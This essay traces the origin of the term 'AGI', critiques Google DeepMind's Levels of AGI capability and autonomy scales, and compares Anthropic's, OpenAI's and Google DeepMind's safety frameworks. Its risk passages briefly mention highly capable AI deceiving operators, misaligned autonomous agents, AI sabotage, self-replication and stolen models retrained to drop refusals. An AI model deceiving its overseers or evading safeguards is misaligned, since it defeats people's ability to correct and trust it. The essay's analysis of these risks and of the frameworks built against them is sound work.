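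Voss has a better documented claim to early use. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), from 22 August 2002, uses "AGI" throughout and explains what he meant by it. The chapter was subtitled "the direct path to AGI" when the book was still called "Real AI".

Biographical notes about Voss also disagree on the date. The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss* states that he coined the term with others in 2001, while MPCR Lab's *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss* gives 2002. Both notes probably rely on Voss's own account, so neither is independent evidence.

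### Whether they named the same thing

When two people use the same phrase for different things, the earlier one gets credit for the phrase but not for the other's concept. The early definitions of AGI differ in what they require.

| Definition | Must it match people? | Must it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Yes, wherever industry or the military needs a human mind | It must acquire general knowledge |
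| Voss, 2002 | No, animal-level ability can count | Yes, this is the main requirement |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | No | Yes, including how to solve problems unknown when it was built |
| Legg, as given by Morris and colleagues | Yes, on the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Not mentioned separately |

A robot that learned new things as readily as a dog does could count as generally intelligent for Voss, who thought that generality came in degrees and was working on roughly animal-level abilities himself. It would fall far short of Gubrud's and Legg's definitions. Goertzel and Pennachin might want to know how complex the problems it could solve were and how well it understood itself, but they wouldn't have rejected it merely for being less capable than a person. They argued in their preface that "human-level" was a poor standard, since people vary so much and a machine might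 think quite differently.

Gubrud's and Legg's definitions are much closer to each other. Both ask whether a machine can do what people do with their minds, and they differ mainly in the range of tasks. Gubrud required only abilities relevant to the job, so a machine that could run any factory and plan any battle but couldn't follow a novel might meet his definition. It would fail Legg's test if people can typically follow a novel.

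Morris and colleagues also criticise Gubrud's definition for emphasising processes as well as capabilities, because it requires systems that rival the brain in complexity. The definition does require this, but in the next two sentences Gubrud said that the systems need not be modelled on the brain, and that "what matters" is whether they can replace human brains in various tasks. His test is mostly about capability, and closer to Legg's than the criticism suggests.

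A smaller difficulty is that Gubrud defined *advanced* artificial general intelligence, which leaves room for a less advanced kind that doesn't yet rival the brain. Morris and colleagues dropped "advanced" when they quoted him, although their own scale has an "Emerging AGI" level for systems well below human experts. Gubrud probably didn't intend two grades, since he sometimes left the word out himself.

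Gubrud and Legg named nearly the same thing, at least if Legg already had his later definition in mind when he suggested the book's title. Morris and colleagues cite a work of his from 2008, several years later, for that definition. Gubrud's definition is closer to Legg's than the book's is.

### How later writers divided the credit

Goertzel and Pennachin did not mention Gubrud in their preface. They wrote that this body of work "has not been given a name before" and that they were naming it "Artificial General Intelligence". Their claim is still defensible if read narrowly, because Gubrud had named a kind of machine and they were naming a line of research. In their introductory chapter, they thanked Legg for "careful reviews and insightful suggestions", but did not say that the title was one of them.

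When asked in 2011 whether he had invented the term, Goertzel answered "not quite!" He credited Legg with the phrase and himself with spreading it. He said someone had told him about Gubrud's article a few years after he began using the term, and he invited readers to send him earlier examples.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues, with Legg as a co-author, credited Gubrud with the "original use" and wrote that Legg and Goertzel "popularized" the term among computer scientists in 2001. That date is hard to accept because, although Legg may have suggested the term that year, the group's earliest known public use is the email of April 2002. The wording also leaves out the group's own coinage, so a reader could easily think that Legg and Goertzel took the term from Gubrud.

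*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same people, including Legg, says that Gubrud used the term first and that Legg "independently coined" it in 2001 "without knowledge of Gubrud's work". This gives Legg more credit than the 2023 paper did. The later paper also misquotes Gubrud, describing his systems as usable in any phase of "operations" and leaving out the words "industrial or military" without marking the gap. This may be a copying error, but it makes his definition look broader, and more like Legg's, than it was.

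Legg's claim that he came up with the term independently is quite likely to be true, though no document proves it. Only Legg can know what he had read, and he is an interested party. Gubrud's paper was written for a gathering of nanotechnology enthusiasts, some of whom also followed AI, so Legg could conceivably have come across the phrase and forgotten it. But according to Goertzel, Gubrud's paper came to light only years afterwards. The phrase was also easy to come up with. Psychologists had long spoken of general intelligence, and Goertzel was writing about programs with "general intelligence" in April 2001, so Legg only had to add "artificial". The sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery is common even for much harder ideas.

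Gubrud's claim is also a little weaker because the term is easy to invent. Somebody may well have put the three words together before 1997, so "first known use" is safer than "first use".

Of the people discussed here, Gubrud was the first to use the phrase and to define it in a way that still resembles the common definition. Legg can claim to have coined it independently, though the evidence is mainly his own word. Voss can claim to have helped choose the title and to have published one of the first uses of the term.

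Goertzel deserves credit for making the term matter, as does Pennachin, whom retellings often omit. Wang accepts that others may have used the term earlier but dates the research field to Goertzel and Pennachin's book. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, annual conferences began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. Nothing suggests that Gubrud's paper led to any of this, and people would probably still say "AGI" today if he had never written it.

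Popular accounts tend to give the most credit to the person who spread the term. IBM says in an explainer on AGI that Goertzel popularised it in 2007 at Legg's suggestion, which is fair except that the date is too late. *A Conversation with the AI Pioneer Who Coined ‘AGI’* (2025), an episode of the podcast AI-Curious, also credits Goertzel with coining the term, fourteen years after he publicly said he hadn't.

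## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris (2024) writes that a hundred AI experts would probably give a hundred different definitions of AGI. The remark appears in *Levels of AGI*, a short summary of the scale that Morris and seven Google DeepMind colleagues had proposed in November 2023. One of the seven, Shane Legg, had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel two decades earlier. The scale is a grid of performance against generality rather than a single line between AGI and everything else.

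"Levels of AGI" sets numerical thresholds for performance but not for generality, because the researchers deliberately left open which tasks count and how many a system must master. As a result, a system's rating can differ by two levels depending on which sentence of the paper you apply.

### From nine definitions to six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine prominent accounts of what AGI, or something close to it, would be.

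| Source | What would qualify |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A machine that people can't tell from a person in a text conversation |
| John Searle, 1980 | "Strong AI", a computer that really has a mind |
| Mark Gubrud, 1997 | Systems that rival the brain and can replace it in industry and war |
| Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel | A machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do |
| Murray Shanahan, 2015 | AI that can learn to do as broad a range of tasks as a human |
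| OpenAI, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | Flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's |
| Mustafa Suleyman, 2023 | AI that can turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, 2023 | The leading language models of the time, because they were so general |

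Not all of these are definitions of AGI. Searle described strong AI to argue against it, and Suleyman called his version "artificial capable intelligence". Giving Legg and Goertzel a shared definition is also odd, since Goertzel's book had rejected "human-level" as a standard.

The first principle is to judge a system by its capabilities and not by the processes behind them, so a system could be AGI without being conscious. Morris and colleagues arrived at this principle by considering ideas from Turing, Searle and Gubrud. They object that Turing's test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that language models already pass some versions of it, but they agree with him that whether a machine thinks is a separate question from what it can do. Searle's strong AI requires a mind, and scientists have no agreed way to check for one. Gubrud compared AGI with the brain, but modern language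 models do well without learning the way people do.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could discuss almost anything, work in many languages and pick up a task from a few examples. The second principle, which requires performance as well as generality, is a reply to them. A model that will attempt any kind of mathematics but often gets the answer wrong meets only the requirement for generality. Marcus had covered both requirements by asking for reliability as well as flexibility.

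The third principle is to focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Legg's definition already left out physical work, but one of Marcus's five sample challenges, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, requires a robot. Morris and colleagues say physical skills make a system more general but don't require them. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, for example by learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Here Morris and colleagues followed Shanahan, who had made learning central.

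OpenAI's definition depends on economic value, which a system produces only when people use it. Laws or public opinion might prevent that for years. The fourth principle is therefore to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not it has been deployed. A program that could read X-rays as well as a radiologist would get credit for that ability even if the law barred it from hospitals.

Suleyman's challenge to make a million dollars sets a narrow goal, and an AI that pursues only profit could do harm along the way. But the task is long, complicated and real, unlike many AI tests. The fifth principle, "ecological validity", takes its name from a psychology term for how closely a test resembles real life. It calls for tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons, even if a computer can't easily score them.

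The sixth principle is to describe the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. Each of the nine definitions sets a single threshold, but most of them can fit on one scale as different levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at their "Emerging" level, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman one level up at "Competent", and OpenAI's two levels above that at "Virtuoso". The last placement is debatable, because if "outperform humans" means outperforming a typical worker, OpenAI's definition belongs at Competent too.

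The six principles are better read as the researchers' own view of what a useful definition needs, illustrated by the nine definitions, than as conclusions that follow from them. Someone who started from the same list but cared more about robots could have kept Marcus's kitchen task.

### The grid

The performance levels run from 0 to 5, and each has a narrow and a general version. Narrow systems handle a defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples below date from 2023.

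| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from descriptions | None yet |
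| 4 Virtuoso (now Exceptional) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None yet |

The levels in the general column are called Emerging AGI, Competent AGI and so on, up to artificial superintelligence (ASI) at Level 5. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches what most people had meant by AGI, and expect that reaching it could bring rapid social change.

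The scale compares Level 1 systems with unskilled people and higher-level systems with adults who have the relevant skill. Between Levels 1 and 2, therefore, the comparison group changes and the required performance rises. An AI that does worse than an unskilled person has no level, because Level 0 covers only things that aren't AI.

The top level has a different problem. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might do things no human can, such as communicating with animals, and that a system with any such ability outperforms everyone at it by definition. By that reasoning, a program that correctly translated only one whale call in ten would be superhuman at whale translation.

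The researchers based their ratings on published descriptions and their own experience of the systems, not on a common test, and at least one rating doesn't follow their rule. They put DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but the rule requires a system to outperform 90 per cent of people who can draw. They said they didn't rate it higher because it had trouble drawing hands and text.

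*Levels of AGI* adds that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent (Level 2) in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that got the best out of it. It cites as evidence the online marketplaces where skilled users sold such prompts. The official rating is Level 3, because the fourth principle counts a system's potential. Level 2 would be more informative for an office deciding whether to buy the software.

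### One system, two answers

If a hypothetical system performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 60 per cent of cognitive tasks and at the 40th percentile on the rest, what is its level?

The answer depends on the share of tasks on which a system must reach a threshold. Call that share $q$, and let $s_L$ be the share of tasks on which the system meets the threshold for Level $L$. Its level is the highest $L$ for which $s_L \geq q$. If the 40th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person, then

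$$s_1 = 1,\quad s_2 = 0.6,\quad s_3 = 0.6,\quad s_4 = 0.$$

In introducing the grid, Morris and colleagues write that a Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile "on most cognitive tasks", and they apply the same "most tasks" requirement to the other levels. If "most" means more than half, the invented system, which reaches Level 3 on 60 per cent of tasks, is an Expert AGI.

In a later footnote about testing, "Levels of AGI" sets no value for $q$ but predicts "a very high percentage", though probably not 100. It gives 90 per cent as an example of the kind of rule it hesitates to set. With $q$ at 0.9, the system fails both Level 3 and Level 2, since it reaches the 50th percentile on only 60 per cent of tasks. That makes it an Emerging AGI, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023.

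No value of $q$ makes this system Competent (Level 2). It is at Level 3 when $q$ is at most 0.6 and at Level 1 when $q$ is higher. The two readings also differ in which improvements raise the system's level. If engineers raised its performance on the weaker 40 per cent of tasks from the 40th to the 50th percentile, it would move from Level 1 to Level 2 on the strict reading but stay at Level 3 on the loose one.

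"Most" can mean "nearly all", and the footnote addresses the question directly, so the strict reading is probably closer to what the researchers intended. But in the same passage, they also write that a system passing "the majority" of a future test can be assumed to have the matching level of generality, which is hard to reconcile with a very high percentage. They also give a third rule there: "several" tasks that people can typically do and the system can't are enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level. On a test with a thousand tasks, the invented system would have 400 failures that could count toward those "several".

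Even with $q$ fixed, the share depends on how one counts tasks. Suppose the system is strong on six of a test's ten tasks and weak on four, one of which is mathematics. If the organisers split mathematics into algebra, geometry, statistics and calculus, and the system is weak at all four, the unchanged system is now strong on six tasks out of thirteen, or 46 per cent, and loses its Expert rating even on the loose reading.

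In their third principle, the researchers treat metacognitive tasks as essential to generality, but they later list as an open question whether a system must always pass certain tasks, "such as metacognitive tasks". If these tasks aren't required, a system that couldn't learn anything new might still count as general, provided it did well enough on everything else.

### The test they did not write

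Morris and colleagues described what a test should measure but deliberately did not propose one, because they considered choosing the tasks immensely complex and thought it needed people from many organisations and disciplines. They also left open what share of the tasks a system must complete, calling it an open research question.

"Levels of AGI" proposes a test that would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, and include open-ended tasks that people might have to judge. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, the test would be a "living" benchmark, with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks. It might borrow from psychologists' tests of people, but only after checks that those tests measure the same thing in a machine.

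The researchers leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI. For self-driving cars, they lean towards allowing it, because the realistic alternative to a robot driver is a person in a modern car with safety aids. The same reasoning could make other thresholds harder to reach every year. If translators normally work with AI, a program would have to beat translators who use AI, and an unchanged program could lose its level as those tools improved.

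Another question is whether to test for dangerous abilities, such as deception or advanced biochemistry. The researchers lean towards including them, since most also have good uses, and suggest running the tests in isolated environments. But they accept that malicious developers could train their systems to do well on a public test.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival AI company Anthropic, welcomed the scale nine days after it appeared. In *Import AI 348*, Clark (2023) hoped that people defining AGI for policy could now point to it, because its baseline was rough human performance, "which is measurable". Performance on any one task is measurable, but a law that used the term "Competent AGI" would still need a list of tasks and a pass mark. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues called the levels "a first step" and proposed a way to measure the abilities involved.

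### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues added a second scale, also numbered from 0 to 5, for the role an AI plays in a task, because a system's capability doesn't determine how much freedom people give it.

| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Example | What makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable |
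| 1 | Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the work | Using AI for scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
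| 5 | Agent | The AI acts on its own | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI or ASI |

The last column shows which capability levels "unlock" a role, the researchers' term for making it possible to use AI successfully in that way. People may still choose not to. For example, a driving instructor may prefer a car with no automation even when perfect self-driving cars are available, and a school may ban AI from an exam. The predictions in this column are guesses, and so is the 2023 remark that nobody had yet unlocked Level 5.

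A narrow system often needs a higher performance level than a general one to fill the same role. The researchers attribute this to the fact that general systems perform unevenly across tasks. An Emerging AGI, rated Level 1 overall, may be at Level 2 or 3 on some tasks, and people will use it as a consultant for those.

The two scales are easy to mix up because they share level numbers and the name "Expert". On the capability scale, an "Expert AGI" outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults on most tasks, while "AI as an Expert" on the autonomy scale means that the AI leads the work and a person assists. A company could use an Expert AGI purely as a tool, which would put it at Level 3 for capability and Level 1 for autonomy.

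This separation is useful for thinking about risk, since a highly capable system that only answers questions poses different dangers from one that can spend money. Morris and colleagues expect mostly human misuse below Expert AGI. At that level, they expect job losses, but fewer of the mistakes that weaker systems make. They associate the most extreme risks with the top two levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. The risks they list on the autonomy scale include over-reliance at Level 1, one-sided relationships with chatbots at Level 3, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, at Level 5.

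In describing Level 5, Morris and colleagues write that their definition implicitly assumes that an agent can act in an aligned way without constant oversight and knows when to consult a person. This is puzzling, because a misaligned system could then never be at Level 5, and misalignment couldn't be one of the level's risks. Perhaps they meant that people might make a system an agent before it was fit for the role. Either way, anyone using the scale has to decide whether Level 5 describes the freedom a system has or the freedom it can safely handle.

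### Versions, and the ratings that stayed behind

The researchers have changed the paper several times and the scale hardly at all.

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2023 | First version, on the preprint site arXiv | |
| 5 January 2024 | First revision | New references, including Google's model Gemini |
| 22 May and 5 June 2024 | Two more revisions | New title by the second of them |
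| July 2024 | Proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | Title begins with "Position" |
| 24 September 2025 | Latest revision | "Virtuoso" becomes "Exceptional" |

ICML accepted "Levels of AGI" as a position paper, which argues for a view and needn't report experiments. Morris and colleagues added "Position:" to the front of the title there and changed "Levels of AGI: Operationalizing Progress" to "Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress". In their comment on the 2025 revision, they mention only the title and the new name for Level 4. The conflict between "most" and "a very high percentage" is in both the January 2024 and September 2025 versions.

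The ratings of language models are also old. As of September 2023, they put ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 at Competent for short essays and simple coding but only Emerging for most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The researchers recommended that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks, which would be more informative than one overall number.

"Levels of AGI" added one later rating in January 2024, when it listed Gemini, announced the month before, among its examples of Emerging AGI. In a summary published that month, Morris gave "today's generative language models" the same overall rating but rated their best skills slightly higher than the paper had, as "Competent or even Expert" on some narrow tasks.

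The 2025 revision kept the 2023 assessment, which has caused some confusion. Todd's 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* reports that the paper, "even in its 2025 update", puts AI at emerging but not competent AGI. That describes the document accurately, but it isn't evidence of what the researchers thought of 2025 models, because the sentence in question is about ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

None of the paper's eight authors seems to have published a placement of newer models on the grid. In December 2025 Legg appeared on a podcast whose description, in *The arrival of AGI* (2025), advertises an account of his levels "from minimal AGI to full AGI". These may be a simplification for listeners or a different scale, but in either case Legg was no longer relying on the paper's own labels in public.

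### Whom the researchers credit, and who credits them

Morris and colleagues credit SAE with the idea of using levels. They argue that levels of AGI could help discussions of policy and progress, as SAE's levels did for self-driving cars. Like SAE's scale, both of theirs run from 0 to 5 and start with a level that has no automation or no AI. They don't say whether they took this numbering from SAE, and many scales start at zero, so the shared numbering is only a resemblance.

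"Levels of AGI" is less careful when it compares the contents of its scale with SAE's. It says that a car at SAE's Level 5 would probably also be at Level 5 on Google DeepMind's scale, "Superhuman Narrow AI". A footnote concedes that Google DeepMind's Level 4 might be enough in principle, but suggests that the public may not accept self-driving cars until they drive better than everyone. However, SAE's levels don't measure how well a car drives, so a car that drives badly could be at SAE's Level 5 and only at Level 1 or 2 on Google DeepMind's scale.

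For autonomy, "Levels of AGI" cites three works by Sheridan and his collaborators, including a conference version of the ten levels of 1978. It says these earlier scales took the computer's point of view, by measuring how much control a designer gives up, while its own scale describes styles of interaction between people and AI. This contrast is overdrawn, since some of Sheridan's levels also depend on what the computer tells the person. The later scale does add a link between each role the AI plays and the capabilities and risks that go with it.

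They also cite Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who objects to treating automation as a single line from full human control to full computer control. According to the University of Maryland, Shneiderman wants designers to think in two dimensions, so that a product can have a lot of both automation and human control. A modern camera, for example, focuses by itself, but the photographer decides what to shoot and when. Morris and colleagues call this view compatible with theirs, and from the January 2024 revision on they thank him for discussions. But their autonomy scale is a single line, along which the AI's part grows as the person's shrinks.

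The most recent scale Morris and colleagues cite is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and borrows the idea of levels from the safety rules of biology laboratories. Morris and colleagues describe the policy as "concurrent with this work" and suggest that a future AGI test could include the dangerous abilities in it, which would connect the two scales.

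Anthropic published first, by about six weeks. Morris and colleagues say they consulted the policy on 20 October, before they published. "Concurrent" nevertheless implies that they had already started their own scale, and the September date in their ratings supports this. The two scales also rank different things, so there is little reason to suspect that one came from the other.

Later researchers have borrowed different parts of Google DeepMind's paper. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reuses the grid's levels, percentiles and many of its examples, and states that its table is based on the work of Morris and colleagues. It adds a route through the grid, from Emerging AGI to Expert AGI, for systems that are very good at some tasks and passable at the rest. The invented system that is strong at 60 per cent of tasks would fit that description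 well.

*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) credits Morris and colleagues for the six principles but defines three levels of its own. Level 1, "Embryonic AGI", covers the best systems of 2024, which could match or beat people on particular tests. At Level 2, AI can replace people in many tasks but still needs people to build it. At Level 3, "Ultimate AGI", it can improve itself without human involvement once somebody gives it a goal, however vague. The highest level is therefore defined partly by independence from people, whereas Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale.

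## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and the company frameworks that followed

Morris and colleagues called Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) concurrent with their own scale, but the ASLs have a different purpose from Google DeepMind's levels. Anthropic designed them to trigger safeguards as part of a *responsible scaling policy*. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* quotes METR's definition, under which such a policy specifies the capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections and the conditions that would make it too dangerous to continue without better ones.

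Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. Anthropic still links dangerous abilities to safeguards, but it has largely given up the levels, along with its unconditional promise to pause.

### What came from biology

Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the biosafety levels (BSLs) used in American laboratories that handle microbes. A government manual describes four of these levels. A BSL-1 laboratory, for harmless bacteria, needs little more than a sink, lab coats and safe working habits. At BSL-4, for viruses such as Ebola, researchers may wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

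| Level in 2023 | What the model can do | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be much use to an attacker | Security against opportunistic thieves, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help | Security against criminals and terrorists, intensive attempts by experts to get past the safeguards |
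| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model's level depended on its underlying abilities, even if it had learned to refuse dangerous requests, because someone who stole the model could cheaply train it to stop refusing.

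Anthropic borrowed from biology the idea of numbered sets of precautions, each of which includes the ones below it, but its levels differ from biosafety levels in several ways. As Anthropic pointed out, the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for models that nobody had built. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic also sells access to its models, whereas a laboratory tries to keep its microbes contained, so Anthropic needed one set of measures for possessing a model and another for letting people use it. The government publishes the biosafety manual, whereas Anthropic wrote its own rules.

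Anthropic's 2023 scheme also differed from the one biologists use in having a single label for a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards for it, which caused confusion. Biologists sort microbes into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels, and the two numbers needn't match. HIV is in Risk Group 3, for example, but a hospital laboratory can test blood for it at BSL-2. Anthropic said that "ASL-3" mainly meant a set of safety measures, but it also defined an "ASL-3 model". In October 2024 it restricted the term "ASL" to safeguards and listed the dangerous abilities separately as "capability thresholds", which brought its scheme closer to the one biologists use.

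### Testing before the danger point

A model may acquire a dangerous ability halfway through training, whereas a microbe's dangers are mostly known before it arrives at the laboratory. Anthropic therefore wanted tests that would give an early warning. It measured progress in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power needed to train a model if training methods never improved. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

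Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of $C$. The tests should then give a warning from $C/6$ onwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches $C/6$ and finds nothing. The next test comes at just under

$$4 \times \frac{C}{6} = \frac{2C}{3},$$

which is still short of $C$. If that test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

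The arithmetic works only if somebody can estimate $C$. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. The review, which is on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), also found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic methods for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It dropped the sixfold margin and extended the interval from three months to six.

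### From threshold to safeguard

The latest version of the policy is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new ones. The third concerns AI systems in important positions that might commit sabotage, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research. For known chemical and biological weapons, the process goes roughly like this:

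1. The threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
2. Anthropic tests the model and collects other evidence. The policy sets no pass mark. If science graduates with the model got further in an experiment than graduates with only a search engine, Anthropic would have to judge whether the difference was significant.
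3. For models that reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep up its "ASL-3 protections" or improve on them. These include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and security against theft. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4.
4. The policy also recommends a standard for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that neither use of its product nor theft of the model makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.
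5. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether its models have crossed the threshold and whether its protections are good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

"ASL-3" still appears in the third step as the name of an existing set of protections. The levels once had a much larger role.

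| Version | What happened to the levels |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | They classify models and set the precautions for each class. Anthropic promises to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and so on upwards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | They refer only to safeguards, and separate capability thresholds trigger them |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic drops the promise to define the next level in advance |
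| 3.0, February 2026 | They no longer determine what future models will need |

Anthropic's reason for the 2025 change was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". One model might be dangerous in biology but useless for AI research, and another the reverse, so neither ranks above the other. A single scale would force Anthropic to give both models the same precautions or to treat one as more advanced.

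Anthropic made the 2026 change for a different reason. It had come to think that fixed lists of precautions for future models were "overly rigid", and that it was better to specify what a developer must argue. This is sensible if nobody knows which precautions will work. But an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a list, because even experts may disagree about whether it is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in the policy.

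### Two other frameworks

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model at "High" could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it. The first version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because they played no part in how it ran the framework.

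Google DeepMind introduced its Critical Capability Levels in May 2024, as part of its Frontier Safety Framework. Each level marks a point at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Google DeepMind calls all of its levels "critical", which can mislead people who also read OpenAI's framework, where the word refers only to the upper of two thresholds.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
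|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Steps | Two for weapons, one for each other area | Two in each area | One or two in each area |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |

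All three frameworks rank dangerous abilities area by area and don't give a model a single overall level, so readers learn little from them about how advanced a model is in general. A model could be unable to do most office work and still reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, had its first real test in 2026. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

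On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its coming model Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's next steps, which it took partly because of a separate security incident. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and let some work on Astra continue under stricter security. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at Critical. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

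The threshold had an effect, since OpenAI delayed research and spent heavily on security. It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising to "evolve" the framework, and in late September *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described how OpenAI was working on a way to codify its new training practices. OpenAI could reply that its August announcement had already specified the safeguards, but a rule that a company can satisfy with a blog post during the emergency is weaker than one it wrote beforehand.

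### Stated debts and resemblances

Anthropic credited others generously in 2023. It wrote that its commitments were "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now METR, were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It had also consulted ARC Evals on its tests of autonomy, and the team behind a forthcoming report from the think tank RAND on its security measures. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic said that the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals' parent organisation, had "initially suggested" responsible scaling policies. Anthropic claimed only to be the first major AI company to publish one.

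By Anthropic's own account, it got the idea of responsible scaling policies from ARC Evals. The publication dates alone could suggest the reverse, because ARC Evals published its explanation of these policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy came out.

Anthropic has credited ARC Evals (now METR) with the idea for the policy and US biosafety practice with the model for its levels. Version 3.4 of the policy mentions neither. Leaving out biosafety is reasonable now that the levels matter so little, but the policy still depends on METR's idea, and someone who reads only the current version won't learn where that idea came from.

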